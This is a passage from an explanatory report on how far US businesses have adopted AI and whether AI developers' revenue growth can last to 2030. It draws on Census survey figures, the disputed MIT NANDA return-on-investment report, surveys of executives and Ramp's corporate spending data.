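# Business adoption of AI, and whether demand will saturate before 2030

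## The question, and how many businesses use AI

Business adoption of AI is the spread of artificial intelligence into companies' everyday work, such as writing and searching documents, programming or answering customers. Since ChatGPT launched in late 2022, this market has centered on software built on large language models, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell to firms by subscription or metered use. The leading developers' revenue has lately grown about threefold a year, and observers disagree about whether that pace can last until 2030.

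A lot of money depends on the answer. Capital expenditure by Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle totalled $412 billion in 2025, about 1.31% of US GDP, according to TechInformed, a technology news site citing a Federal Reserve note. In November 2025 The Economist judged demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy" in *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, based on an official survey of American firms. A year later the same survey points to much stronger demand, partly because of how the statisticians worded one question.

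### Breadth, depth and saturation

A simple identity keeps the argument in order:

*revenue = number of businesses × share that buy × spending per buyer*

Multiply the number of businesses by the share that buy and the result is the breadth of adoption, meaning how many businesses are customers. Spending per buyer is its depth. Where a developer bills by use, depth breaks down further:

*spending = tokens × price per token*

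A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of a word, that a model processes or generates. If the price per token halves while a customer uses four times as many tokens, the customer's bill doubles, so revenue can rise even as prices fall.

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates multiply too. Revenue triples in a year in which the number of buyers grows by half and each buyer spends twice as much. The number of businesses in a country changes slowly, which leaves the share that buy and the spending per buyer to do nearly all the work. (Private subscribers and customers abroad add revenue of their own. Most of the evidence on breadth is American and concerns firms.)

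Saturation is the point at which total spending nearly stops growing because few new buyers or new uses remain. If every firm that will ever buy AI already does so, and each doubles its spending, revenue still doubles. Total spending can also grow after existing customers reach their limit, as long as new ones keep arriving. Growth can also slow without demand being saturated. A developer whose annual sales go from $10 billion to $30 billion and then to $60 billion has slowed from threefold growth to twofold, yet it added $20 billion in the first year and $30 billion in the next. Revenue could miss the threefold pace every year from now to 2030 without coming near saturation.

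### How the Census Bureau counts

The best official evidence on how many businesses use AI is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the US Census Bureau has used to track AI since September 2023. According to *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), the Bureau draws a new sample of about 1.2 million businesses each year from nearly all US employers. It leaves out farms, railroads, religious organizations, private households and government. It divides the sample into six panels of about 200,000 and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every twelve weeks for a year.

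The Bureau asks two standing questions about AI: whether the business used it in the last two weeks, and whether it expects to be using it during the next six months. The adoption rate is the share answering yes to the first question. Respondents can also answer "Do not know", and about 10 or 11% did so in late 2025. Those answers stay in the denominator, which lowers the published rate slightly. If 18% answer yes and 11% are unsure, the adoption rate among firms that gave a definite answer is about 20%.

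Participation is voluntary, and most businesses do not reply. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 117,000 businesses replied during a twelve-week supplement on AI that began in November 2025, a response rate of around 10%. The Bureau reweights the replies by state, sector and size of business to account for those that do not reply, but it cannot correct for differences it does not observe. If firms that use AI are more willing to fill in an online form than similar firms that do not, the published rate is too high, and the margin of error does not reflect this because it covers only random sampling error. The size adjustment is also coarse for larger businesses, since it puts a business with 25 employees in the same class as one with 25,000.

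### A question that changed twice

Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". Since November 17 of that year it has asked about use "in any of its business functions". A bakery that had a chatbot write its advertisements could truthfully answer no to the old question and yes to the new one.

The economist Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that the measured share of firms using AI rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, then jumped to about 18% with the new wording. That jump is not evidence that use nearly doubled in a few weeks. No single conversion factor joins the two series, because the effect of the change varied by sector. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, found that it raised the measured rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in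 manufacturing. A government shutdown also stopped all collection from October 6 to November 16, 2025, leaving a six-week gap between the old series and the new one.

The Economist's gloomy article relied on the old wording. It reported that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall among firms of more than 250 people. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, a programmer's reworking of the Census files, puts AI use among these large firms at around 12% in September 2025 under the old question, around 30% in February 2026 under the new one, and 40.7% by October. The rise does not prove that the dip was an error, since the old question covered a narrower kind of use. But a dip of a point or two in a narrow measure was weak evidence that demand was failing, and nothing in the following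 year supports that conclusion.

The Bureau changed the wording again on October 19, 2026, this time because of an executive order. The survey now asks businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note in brackets that this was formerly AI. The new term has made little visible difference to the national figures so far. Kent Applied, a consultancy for health care companies, keeps a running table of them in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. It shows 24.6% of firms using AI in the last survey before the change, 24.2% in the first one after it, and 25.0% in the newest, which covers the two weeks to November 1, 2026.

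### A quarter of firms, unevenly spread

AI use has grown steadily under the broader question. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* put the share of businesses using AI between 17 and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026. In the table, the share rose by 2.0 points in the eighteen weeks from mid-December to mid-April and by 3.4 points in the next eighteen weeks. The gains grew over that period, whereas one would expect them to shrink if the share were about to level off.

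AI use varies widely by industry. In the spring of 2026 the rate was 39.7% in the Information sector, which includes software and publishing, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Use also varied by size, reaching 37% among firms with at least 250 employees. The Bureau found a significant increase over the half-year only among firms with 20 employees or more. However, reported use has since risen among firms with one to four employees, from under 20% in the spring to an average of 23.3% over the six surveys to early October.

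The pattern by business size explains most of the confusion about adoption figures. The table shows Allen's population shares beside Willison's autumn averages.

| Employees | Share of US firms | Share of employment | Firms using AI, average to October 4, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 21–24% |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

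Fewer than one firm in a hundred has 250 or more employees, but those firms employ more than half of the workforce. An adoption rate that counts every firm equally therefore mostly measures AI use among very small businesses. An employment-weighted rate gives larger firms more weight by measuring the share of workers whose employer uses AI.

If nine firms have 5 workers each, a tenth has 155, and only the tenth uses AI, adoption is 10% by firm and 77.5% by employment (155 of 200 workers). Both figures are correct, but the second includes every worker at the large firm, even if only one department uses AI.

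The gap is smaller in the real data because many small firms use AI and most large firms, by this measure, do not. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* puts adoption during the supplement at 18% of firms, or 32% when weighted by employment. The rate reached 50 to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance.

### What firms do with it, and why others abstain

The supplement also covered which of fifteen business functions adopters used AI in. Most adopters (57%) used it in three or fewer. Sales and marketing was the most common, at 52% of users, followed by strategy and business development at 45% and IT at 41%. Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common.

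Employees' own use of AI was slightly more common than formal adoption. Workers used AI for some work task in 23% of firms, or 41% when weighted by employment. When they used generative AI, which produces text or images, they used it for writing or editing in 85% of cases, for finding information or technical help in 50%, and for analyzing documents in 47%. These uses are mostly light, since a few paragraphs of text take few tokens.

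According to the working paper, 66% of users relied on AI only to augment employees' work, and just 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it. But in the national figures in the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, 51.5% of AI-using firms chose "none of the above" when the Bureau asked whether AI had supplemented, replaced or added tasks. Both figures can be right only if the 66% is a share of the firms that reported some effect. In that case, about half of the businesses that used AI had noticed no change in their tasks. In the same release, 16.1% of users had replaced existing software or equipment with AI, while 10.1% had replaced an employee's task, so some of the new spending probably comes from existing software budgets.

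During the supplement, 56.2% of all firms said they did not plan to use AI in the next six months, and another 22.2% were unsure. The most common reason for not planning to use it was that AI did not apply to the business. Roughly 20% had safety concerns and a similar share lacked knowledge of what AI can do, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly*. In North Carolina, which tracks the national average closely, about 63% of firms not planning to use AI called it not applicable and only about 7% mentioned cost, according to the NC Department of Commerce.

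If so few firms stay away from AI because of its price, lower prices will not bring in many new buyers and will affect revenue mainly by increasing use among existing ones. Firms that answer "not applicable" are judging the products they know about today, and better products or a competitor's example may change their answer.

### Can firms predict their own use?

The six-month question would be a useful early warning of saturation if the answers were reliable. Highfill and Samuels tested the answers by comparing expected use with actual use two quarters later in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. They describe a learning curve in which adoption at first fell short of firms' expectations, then briefly exceeded them, and has lately come close to them.

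Firms' forecasts of AI use were much more accurate at the end of 2025 than in 2023, according to figures from TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter within six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, slightly more than 20% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, and by the second quarter of 2026 the actual share was a little above 21%. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated the growth in their own AI use.

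*Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, found that the forecasts were within 2 percentage points of the outcome on average. An error of 2 points is large when only 5% of firms use AI. The evidence that recent forecasts are accurate also comes from very little data, because the earlier forecasts used the old wording. That accuracy may not have lasted. Between December 2025 and May 2026, no more than 23% of firms expected to be using AI six months later, but by November 1 the rate was 25.0%. Firms now seem to underestimate their own adoption slightly. Six-month forecasts are also of little use for predicting adoption in 2030.

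### Why other surveys find so much more

Much higher numbers often appear in the news. Allen compares three surveys from the end of 2025. In BTOS, 18% of firms used AI. In the Real-Time Population Survey, which surveys individuals, 41% of workers used generative AI on the job. In the Survey of Business Uncertainty, for which the Atlanta Fed questions senior executives, 78% of the labor force worked at firms that used AI, and 54% at firms that used large language models.

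Allen attributes most of the spread to whom each survey samples and what it counts. Firms with fewer than 50 employees supply 89.6% of responses to the BTOS and 38.2% of responses to the executives' survey. Firms with 250 or more employees supply 2.2% and 27.4%, respectively. A random sample of workers also leans toward big employers, because each one employs more people.

Weighting alone cannot close the gap, since it raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%. John Haltiwanger, who co-wrote the working paper, describes a further step in the Richmond Fed interview *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). When he restricts the Census data to AI-intensive sectors and gives larger firms more weight, he gets adoption of 50 to 70%, in line with what the Federal Reserve banks found from samples with a similar mix. This is good evidence that the surveys agree about that kind of firm, but it does not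 justify applying 78% to the whole economy.

Other differences probably account for the rest. BTOS respondents may count only substantial use of AI. Some do not know whether their colleagues use it. Executives may feel pressure to report AI use as proof of efficiency. Allen recommends using BTOS for the share of businesses that use AI, the workers' survey for the share of workers who do, and the executives' figure as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

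### How far breadth can carry revenue

New customers alone cannot keep revenue tripling every year to the end of 2028, let alone 2030, because adoption cannot pass 100%. From 19.8%, the Census Bureau's reading for early May 2026, adoption can rise at most about fivefold, which is enough for about one and a half years of tripling. From the newest reading, 25.0%, it can rise at most fourfold, enough for about one and a quarter years. Tripling every year from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 would multiply revenue by 81. Even if every business in the country became a customer, spending per customer would have to rise about twentyfold over those four years, slightly more than doubling each year.

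The real limit is likely to be lower. Large firms have the biggest budgets, but 40.7% of them already use AI, so that share can grow to at most about two and a half times its current level. Most of the firms that don't yet use AI are small, and many of them see no use for it.

However, the ceiling applies to the number of businesses that use AI, and some of them pay nothing, so the number of paying customers may start lower and have more room to grow. It is hard to tell from the surveys how much lower. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of the businesses whose bills pass through the payments company Ramp already paid for AI in September 2026, but this group differs from the Census sample.

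### What a yes leaves out

In the Census count, a plumber who asked a free chatbot to word one invoice counts the same as a bank with thousands of programmers on metered coding tools. Surveys that measure time spent using AI show that use can be widespread but light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of firms used AI, and that more than two thirds of the executives used it regularly themselves, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Among American workers, 43% used AI on the job in early 2026, but time spent using it made up 5.2% of all hours worked.

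The question also doesn't cover what businesses pay for AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* urged the Census Bureau to add an item on AI spending to its main annual business survey, when the Bureau was planning to drop some of its detail on software spending. A yes also doesn't show whether a firm has found AI worth its price or will give it up after a two-week trial.

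The most serious gap for the revenue question is in the data on tokens. Allen points out that heavy use in a few areas, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the investment in AI. In that case, most of the industry's revenue could come from a small fraction of the firms that report using AI, and total revenue could change little whether the national adoption rate levels off or keeps rising.

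## Whether AI projects pay: the MIT NANDA report and surveys of executives

AI revenue can last until 2030 only if firms keep finding AI worth its price. One test is whether they see a measurable return, meaning an effect on revenue or costs that they can attribute to AI. The best-known figure, that 95% of organizations see no such return, comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from Project NANDA, which was then part of the MIT Media Lab. When the press picked up the figure in August 2025, shares in Nvidia, Microsoft and other technology companies were falling sharply. A Fortune article, *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025), links the fall to the report and to a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a bubble in AI startups.

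### How the NANDA team got its figures

Between January and June 2025, the team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed people at 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. Press accounts inflated these numbers. Kahn, for example, reported that the team interviewed 150 executives and surveyed 350 employees.

The MIT NANDA report gives separate estimates for general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and for tools made for a particular task, such as analyzing contracts. For each kind, it estimates how many organizations had investigated the product, how many had run a pilot (a limited trial) and how many had put it into production (regular use). The last two rows of this table can be calculated from the first three.

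| Share of organizations | General-purpose chatbots | Task-specific tools |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 80% | 60% |
| Piloted | 50% | 20% |
| Successfully implemented | 40% | 5% |
| Implemented, out of those that investigated | 50% | 8% |
| Implemented, out of those that piloted | 80% | 25% |

The MIT NANDA report counted a task-specific tool as successfully implemented if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. The wording is demanding, but the evidence required was weak, since a remark was enough and nobody checked the accounts. An appendix defines success differently, as deployment beyond the pilot phase with measurable performance indicators, with returns measured six months after the pilot.

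### Five percent of what?

The table does not support the executive summary's claim that "95% of organizations are getting zero return". Of every 100 organizations, 40 never investigated a task-specific tool and another 40 investigated one without running a pilot. The 95% includes all 80 as failures. It also leaves out chatbot use, so a firm whose entire staff worked happily with ChatGPT would be among the 95% if it had never bought a specialized tool.

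Of the 20 organizations that ran a pilot, five (25%) succeeded. That is the relevant figure for how often a trial leads to lasting use, and Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who criticized the report in a broadcast, argues that it should have been the headline. But he overstates the result when he describes it as a quarter of custom applications rapidly turning a profit. Under the report's definition, a tool could succeed by raising productivity without any effect on profit.

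All of these percentages are very imprecise. The funnel appears to rest on the 52 interviews, and 5% of 52 is two or three organizations. If three of 52 succeeded, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 16%. About ten of the 52 would have run a pilot, and for three successes out of ten the interval is 7% to 65%. Even these ranges assume a random sample, and this sample wasn't random because it included only organizations willing to discuss their AI projects.

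The study's timing probably also lowered the success rate. According to the MIT NANDA report, companies with more than $100 million in revenue took nine months or longer to get from a pilot to full implementation, while the fastest mid-sized firms took about 90 days. A large company that began a pilot in late 2024 could have been on schedule in June 2025 and still had no results yet. Some projects also ran on models from 2024, which were far weaker than those on sale now.

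### The criticism and MIT's reply

Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, made the most thorough early criticism in a LinkedIn post, *MIT Report on Generative AI Deployments Criticized for Lack of Evidence* (Werbach 2025). He says he requested the report through a form on the NANDA website, received nothing, and eventually found a copy in someone else's post. The only support he could find in it for the 95% figure was the 5% figure for task-specific tools, and he noted that a tool without a marked and sustained effect can still produce some return. The report describes its figures as "directionally accurate", which makes little sense for a claim that 95% of organizations got exactly zero.

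Werbach's best point is that the report omits the answers to one of its listed interview questions, which asks executives whether they have observed a measurable return from any generative AI deployment. Those answers would have been direct evidence for or against the headline. Werbach called on the team to release its data or retract the report, but added that its failure to prove that most deployments fail is not evidence that they succeed. *Why We Don't Believe MIT NANDA's Weird AI Study* (2025), from the technology research firm Futuriom, endorsed his criticism and called the report's charts incomprehensible.

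MIT has since distanced itself somewhat from the work. Tod Machover, faculty director of the Media Lab, described it as a preliminary piece, not peer-reviewed, that individual researchers had posted briefly to invite feedback. In December 2025 Kimberly Allen, MIT's head of media relations, confirmed that MIT investigators had taken part and said that the work was unpublished and that, as far as MIT knew, nobody had submitted it for peer review.

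The authors also had an interest in one of their conclusions. They blame the failures mainly on a "learning gap", meaning that most AI tools do not remember feedback or adapt to how a firm works. They recommend AI agents that have memory, carry out tasks with little supervision and connect through shared protocols, including NANDA. According to Wiblin, all four authors were developing or selling agent technology, and the report did not disclose this as a conflict of interest. Kahn saw no indication that the team had skewed its results, and the conflict is a better reason to doubt the authors' explanation for the failures than to doubt what 52 organizations told the interviewers. When the authors asked sponsors and users what kept pilots from growing, the top answer was unwillingness to adopt new tools, followed by worries about output quality.

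### Personal accounts and outside partners

The MIT NANDA report deserves more credit than its headline. It lists most of its own weaknesses, including possible selection bias, definitions of success that varied between organizations, and an observation period that may have been too short. It also has useful material on how employees use AI without their employer's involvement.

Only 40% of the companies had bought an official chatbot subscription, but workers at more than 90% of the companies regularly used personal AI tools for work. (A chart in the report mislabels the second figure as the share of workers.) One corporate lawyer's firm had spent $50,000 on a specialized tool for analyzing contracts, but she drafted in ChatGPT because she could steer it and thought its output was better, even though the vendor told her firm that both tools used the same underlying technology.

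This has mixed implications for revenue. When employees choose a tool unprompted, and sometimes pay for it themselves, that is good evidence that it is useful, and their employers are obvious future customers. But a lawyer who replaces a $50,000 product with a $20 monthly subscription also shows how cheaply a firm can meet some of its needs. When a pilot of a specialized tool fails, the vendor may therefore lose a customer while the developer of the underlying model loses little or no revenue.

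Business readers also took from the report that it is better to buy AI tools than to build them. Tools from outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, against about 33% for tools that firms built themselves. The report concedes that this may reflect the organizations more than the approach, since firms that choose partners may differ in risk appetite, procurement skill or technical staff. No mix of these two rates can produce the 25% in the funnel, so the report must have used a different definition of deployment or a different set of projects. A table in the report also presents almost the same numbers, 66% and 33%, as shares of all deployments rather than as success rates. The report admits that it lacks precise data on how many projects of each kind firms had started, which would be needed to calculate a success rate.

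A few organizations did report that they saved $2 million to $10 million a year by ending outsourcing contracts for customer service and document processing, and cut spending on outside creative agencies by 30%. These savings are easy to measure because the company pays its suppliers less. But a procurement executive at a drug company said that when a tool helps a team work faster, it is hard to show the chief executive any effect on revenue or costs.

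### Three quarters positive, nine tenths no effect

Larger surveys avoid the problem of the tiny sample, but their results look even harder to reconcile. In June and July 2025, as the NANDA team was finishing, Wharton and the consultancy GBK Collective surveyed 801 senior decision-makers at American companies with more than 1,000 employees for *Accountable Acceleration* (Korst and Puntoni, 2025). Asked what return their organization's generative AI initiatives had brought so far, "based on internal conversations with colleagues and senior leadership", 74% reported a positive return and 3% a negative one, while 12% thought it too early to tell.

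Respondents could answer that question from impression, and their answers varied with their position. Among vice presidents and above, 81% saw a positive return, compared with 69% of managers and directors, who are usually closer to the daily work. Respondents at the largest companies, with revenue of $2 billion or more, were the least sure, with 57% reporting a positive return and 25% saying it was too early to tell. Respondents in technology and telecoms also reported positive returns more often (88%) than those in retail (54%).

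Korst and Puntoni found that 72% of organizations formally measured their returns. Among those that measured anything, the most common measure, used by 47%, was employee engagement or productivity, with clicks and hours of use as examples. Only 46% tracked profits or losses from generative AI, or about 43% of the whole sample. Many of the 74% that reported a positive return must therefore have done so without a profit figure.

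The four-country survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which central banks helped to run between November 2025 and January 2026, also asked executives how AI had affected sales per employee at their own firm over the past three years. Of those executives, 89% said it had made no difference, but 31% of the firms did not use AI at all. If all of those reported no effect, then about 16% of the firms that did use AI had noticed one, usually a gain. The average effect across all firms was a 0.29% rise in productivity over three years.

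This is better evidence about the economy as a whole than the Wharton poll. The sample is larger and covers firms of all sizes, and respondents were asked about sales per employee, which companies routinely record. The respondents are also who they claim to be. The American panel is unpaid, and the Atlanta Fed checks its members' identities. In paid online surveys of narrow groups such as senior executives, impostors can make up as much as 80% of respondents, according to research that Yotzov and colleagues cite. But sales per employee can miss real benefits. A firm that gets the same work done with less overtime, or answers its customers faster, may sell no more than before.

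A survey of 734 financial executives in late 2025 helps connect the two results. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) compares two measures of productivity from the same respondents. Their answers about revenue and jobs implied that AI had raised revenue per employee by about 0.6% in 2025, but their direct estimates of the productivity gain were higher. Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably reflects delayed revenue and quality improvements that sales figures do not yet capture. Executives may also overrate a tool they have just bought, and the survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

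Executives expect much more from the next few years. Yotzov and colleagues found that they expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over three years, and by 2.3% at American firms, though 60% of all firms still expected no effect. Executives in these panels have a good record of predicting their own firms' sales a year ahead, but no record yet of making three-year forecasts about a technology that changes every few months.

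### How one firm can give three answers

Some surveys ask whether savings have met the company's target, rather than asking about returns or productivity. A single firm could truthfully report a positive return, no measurable effect and savings below target.

Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and $200 million in annual sales. It spends $258,000 on AI, or $258 per employee, the median that large firms planned for 2026 in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues. The tools save staff time worth $400,000, but the company had hoped for $1 million.

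- The return is positive, because the benefit exceeds the cost by $142,000.
- The savings are 60% below target.
- The benefit equals 0.2% of sales. An executive who has to choose between "no impact" and a gain of up to 5% will quite reasonably choose "no impact", especially if staff spent the saved hours on work that brought in no extra sales.

The example depends on most firms spending little on AI. In the same survey, the median small firm (fewer than 500 employees) planned to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median large firm $300,000. Most of this went on subscriptions, services and training. If an hour of work costs a company $50, spending $258 per employee pays for itself once each employee saves about five hours a year. At that price, it would be odd for a firm to cancel just because it couldn't find the benefit in its accounts. The fact that 89% saw no effect on productivity is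 therefore weak evidence that customers are about to leave.

### What happens when the bill grows

Executives' plans pointed the same way in mid-2025, when 88% of the decision-makers surveyed by Korst and Puntoni expected to spend more on generative AI over the following year, and 62% expected an increase of more than 10%. Only 11% of those planning an increase meant to pay for it by cutting spending elsewhere, up from 4% a year earlier. Most of the growth was still to come from new money, which is easier to withdraw in a bad year than money spent on AI that has replaced an older system.

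Usage-based pricing puts more pressure on buyers than a fixed subscription does, but that pressure doesn't always reduce spending. Dropping a project lowers a firm's spending, but redesigning it to send routine requests to a cheaper model may lead the firm to use AI more, and perhaps to spend more.

Firms will face more pressure to prove a return as their AI spending grows. For revenue to keep tripling until 2030, spending per customer would have to rise twentyfold. For the typical large firm, that would mean an increase from $258 per employee to about $5,200. At $50 an hour, each employee would have to save roughly 100 hours a year, or two hours a week, for the firm to break even. A benefit of that size should be visible in a firm's costs or sales, and executives who still saw no effect would have good reason to cut back.

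## What businesses pay: Ramp's spending records

If businesses cut back on AI, their payments will show it, even if their executives say otherwise in surveys. Ramp, an American company that offers corporate cards and bill-payment software, provides a detailed monthly record of such payments. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, publishes the Ramp AI Index, which covered more than 85,000 US businesses by November 2026.

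### How Ramp counts a customer

Ramp's software extracts the text of receipts and bills and identifies AI products by the seller's name and the items listed. Ramp counts a business as adopting AI in a given month if it paid any amount for such a product, so a firm that cancels its only subscription drops out of the count. By contrast, JPMorganChase's *Understanding AI use by small businesses* defines an adopter as a firm that has ever paid for AI. Its adoption rate therefore cannot show customers leaving, and the bank counts current users separately.

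The spending figures include chatbot and coding subscriptions, metered tokens and rented cloud hardware, according to TechInformed. Ramp divides each firm's monthly total by its number of employees and leaves out firms that pay nothing for AI. The token data cover only customers that use Ramp's Token Spend Management, which imports usage and billing records from the AI developers. Ramp warns that these customers do not represent all AI spending on the platform.

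Ramp's customers are not typical American firms either. Less than 10% are software startups, but Ramp describes its customers as high-growth and tech-forward, and they are larger than most US firms. Ramp still reports adoption as a share of "U.S. businesses", and the St. Louis Fed, which recently added the index to its public database, referred to "all businesses".

In September 2026 Ramp's adoption rate was 79.9% in the information sector, 73.7% in finance and 49.9% in retail. These rates are about twice those in the Census Bureau's spring survey for information and finance, and more than three times the survey's rate for retail. A few months of growth cannot explain such gaps, and neither can the mix of industries. The survey also counts free use, which should, if anything, push its figures above Ramp's. Either Ramp's customers are keener on AI than their competitors, or firms understate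 their use in surveys. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) argued that firms underreport their use, though it acknowledged that the concern about its customers was fair. JPMorganChase's records suggest that Ramp's customer base matters a lot, since after six months only 10% of the small firms in the bank's 2025 cohort had ever paid for AI.

The index also misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and subscriptions that employees pay for themselves, which the NANDA interviews suggested were common. Ramp also has a commercial interest in stories about wasted tokens, because they help sell its token-tracking product. It launched the product in July 2026 and said it could cut monthly spending by 12% (Bacudo, 2026, *Ramp launches AI token spend tool for finance teams*). Firms that sign up for the product probably want to spend less, so the token data may exaggerate how fast businesses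 in general are moving to cheaper models.

### A plateau that was not saturation

Adoption on Ramp's measure paused three times in 2025. It slipped in June and recovered in July, according to Ramp (2025). In September it fell by 0.7 points to 43.8%, and Ramp's *Are we in an AI bubble?* (2025) reported that it had fallen or stayed flat in every industry except technology and restaurants. It rose to 44.8% in October (Ramp, *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*) and held at about 45% in November.

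In Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*, Kharazian asked whether the bubble was popping and answered, "I'm not calling it yet." He argued that adoption had climbed earlier in 2025 because models had become much more capable, and that this effect had faded. Another climb would need a new step change, for example in the technology.

Better coding tools probably helped increase adoption. In March 2026, overall adoption passed half, reaching 50.4%, and the share of businesses paying Anthropic jumped from 24.4% to 30.6%, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). Overall adoption was 50.6% in April, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), and had reached 56.8% by October, according to Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

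Ramp revised its method in June 2026, but the revision doesn't seem to explain this rise. In Ramp's current data, adoption was 55.9% in September 2026, 12.1 points higher than a year earlier. That implies 43.8% for September 2025, the same figure Ramp published at the time.

Adoption rose nearly twelve points in the eleven months after the November plateau, so the plateau was not saturation. A flat month means that about as many firms stopped paying for AI as started. Firms that don't pay may have no use for AI, or they may be waiting for a product worth buying, as many evidently were in late 2025. Retention is more informative. Barely half of the companies that subscribed to an AI product in 2022 were still subscribers at the end of that year, compared with more than 80% in 2024. A pause in adoption would be much better evidence of weakening demand if retention were also falling.

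When Ramp shifted its index toward spending, it explained in *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%". That seems to overstate the speed. At the recent pace of about one point a month, adoption on Ramp's own measure would reach 100% in the first half of 2030. In hotels and restaurants, it was still only 33% in September.

### Fewer than 500 firms

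In October 2026, the median firm that paid for AI spent $16.32 per employee per month. The median was $801 among the top 10% of firms and about $10,200 among the top 1%. Over a year, the overall median comes to $196 per employee, not far from the $258 that large firms planned to spend in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues. The median for the top 1% comes to about $122,000 per employee, as much as a good salary.

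About 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms in Ramp's data. That share has held steady even as more firms have started paying, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and Anthropic Get 80% of Revenue From 1% of Customers*. If 57% of 85,000 businesses pay for AI, the top 1% of payers is fewer than 500 firms. Kharazian describes them as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Some of their spending therefore depends on investors' money, so a bad year for startup funding could hurt many of them at once.

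This concentration limits how much new or small customers can add to revenue. Suppose the heavy spenders supply $80 of every $100 and stop increasing their spending. If all the other customers doubled theirs, the total would rise by only 20%. For the total to triple, the others would have to spend $220 instead of $20, or eleven times as much. Spending at the median firm grew by about 6% in October, a monthly rate that would double it within a year, but the increase was 93 cents per employee.

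Heavy spenders may also be limited by their budgets. In September, AI accounted for 5.77% of Ramp customers' non-payroll spending. For revenue to keep tripling until 2030, AI spending per customer would have to rise twentyfold, which would exceed everything these firms now spend outside payroll. Growth on that scale would have to come from wage budgets, the firms' own expansion, or businesses that now spend little on AI.

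### "Cracks in the AI Thesis"

In August 2026 Kharazian began a series of posts questioning the common assumption among investors that businesses will either pay more for better models or use so many more tokens that lower prices won't matter.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* started with the weak uptake of Fable 5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In its first month, Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent. It cost roughly $10 per million tokens, twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which accounted for 25% of OpenAI's tokens. Kharazian concluded that Fable 5 had revealed "a new upper bound" on what businesses will spend on AI.

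That claim goes too far, because one month of sales shows only that most buyers preferred a cheaper model. Kharazian himself later gave a better explanation in an interview with Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*. He said that businesses are willing to pay high prices, but they compare each model with the others on sale, and the mid-priced ones "are also really good". This competition can hold down a developer's revenue even while demand for AI grows.

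The second post, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026), had stronger evidence. The average price per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September. Frontier models' share of tokens dropped from a peak of 53% in August to 45%, and some companies made cheaper models the default for their staff. The top 1% of firms cut their spending per employee by 9.7% in August, although Kharazian noted that many engineers take that month off. At most 3.6% of businesses used open or Chinese models, so most of those switching to cheaper models stayed with the same American developers.

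Uber spent its entire 2026 AI budget in four months, which shows that its staff wanted to use AI. But according to Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* (2026), Uber's president and chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, then said it was hard to connect rising spending on Claude, Anthropic's model, with more value for customers. Other employers had encouraged "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible, and some ranked staff by their use. Amazon and Meta dropped their rankings in May, as Roytburg reports. Some of the spring's spending was probably for show and is unlikely to last.

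### What the revisions changed

Ramp's estimates for the top 1% change a lot as more transactions arrive. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026), a post on a software investor's blog, gives the revised figure for July. The revised figure for September can be calculated from Kharazian's statement that October was up 9%.

| Month in 2026 | First estimate, per employee | Later estimates |
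|---|---|---|
| July | $7,400 | $7,976, then $9,873 |
| August | $7,205 | $8,568 |
| September | $9,568 | about $9,400 |
| October | $10,200 | none yet |

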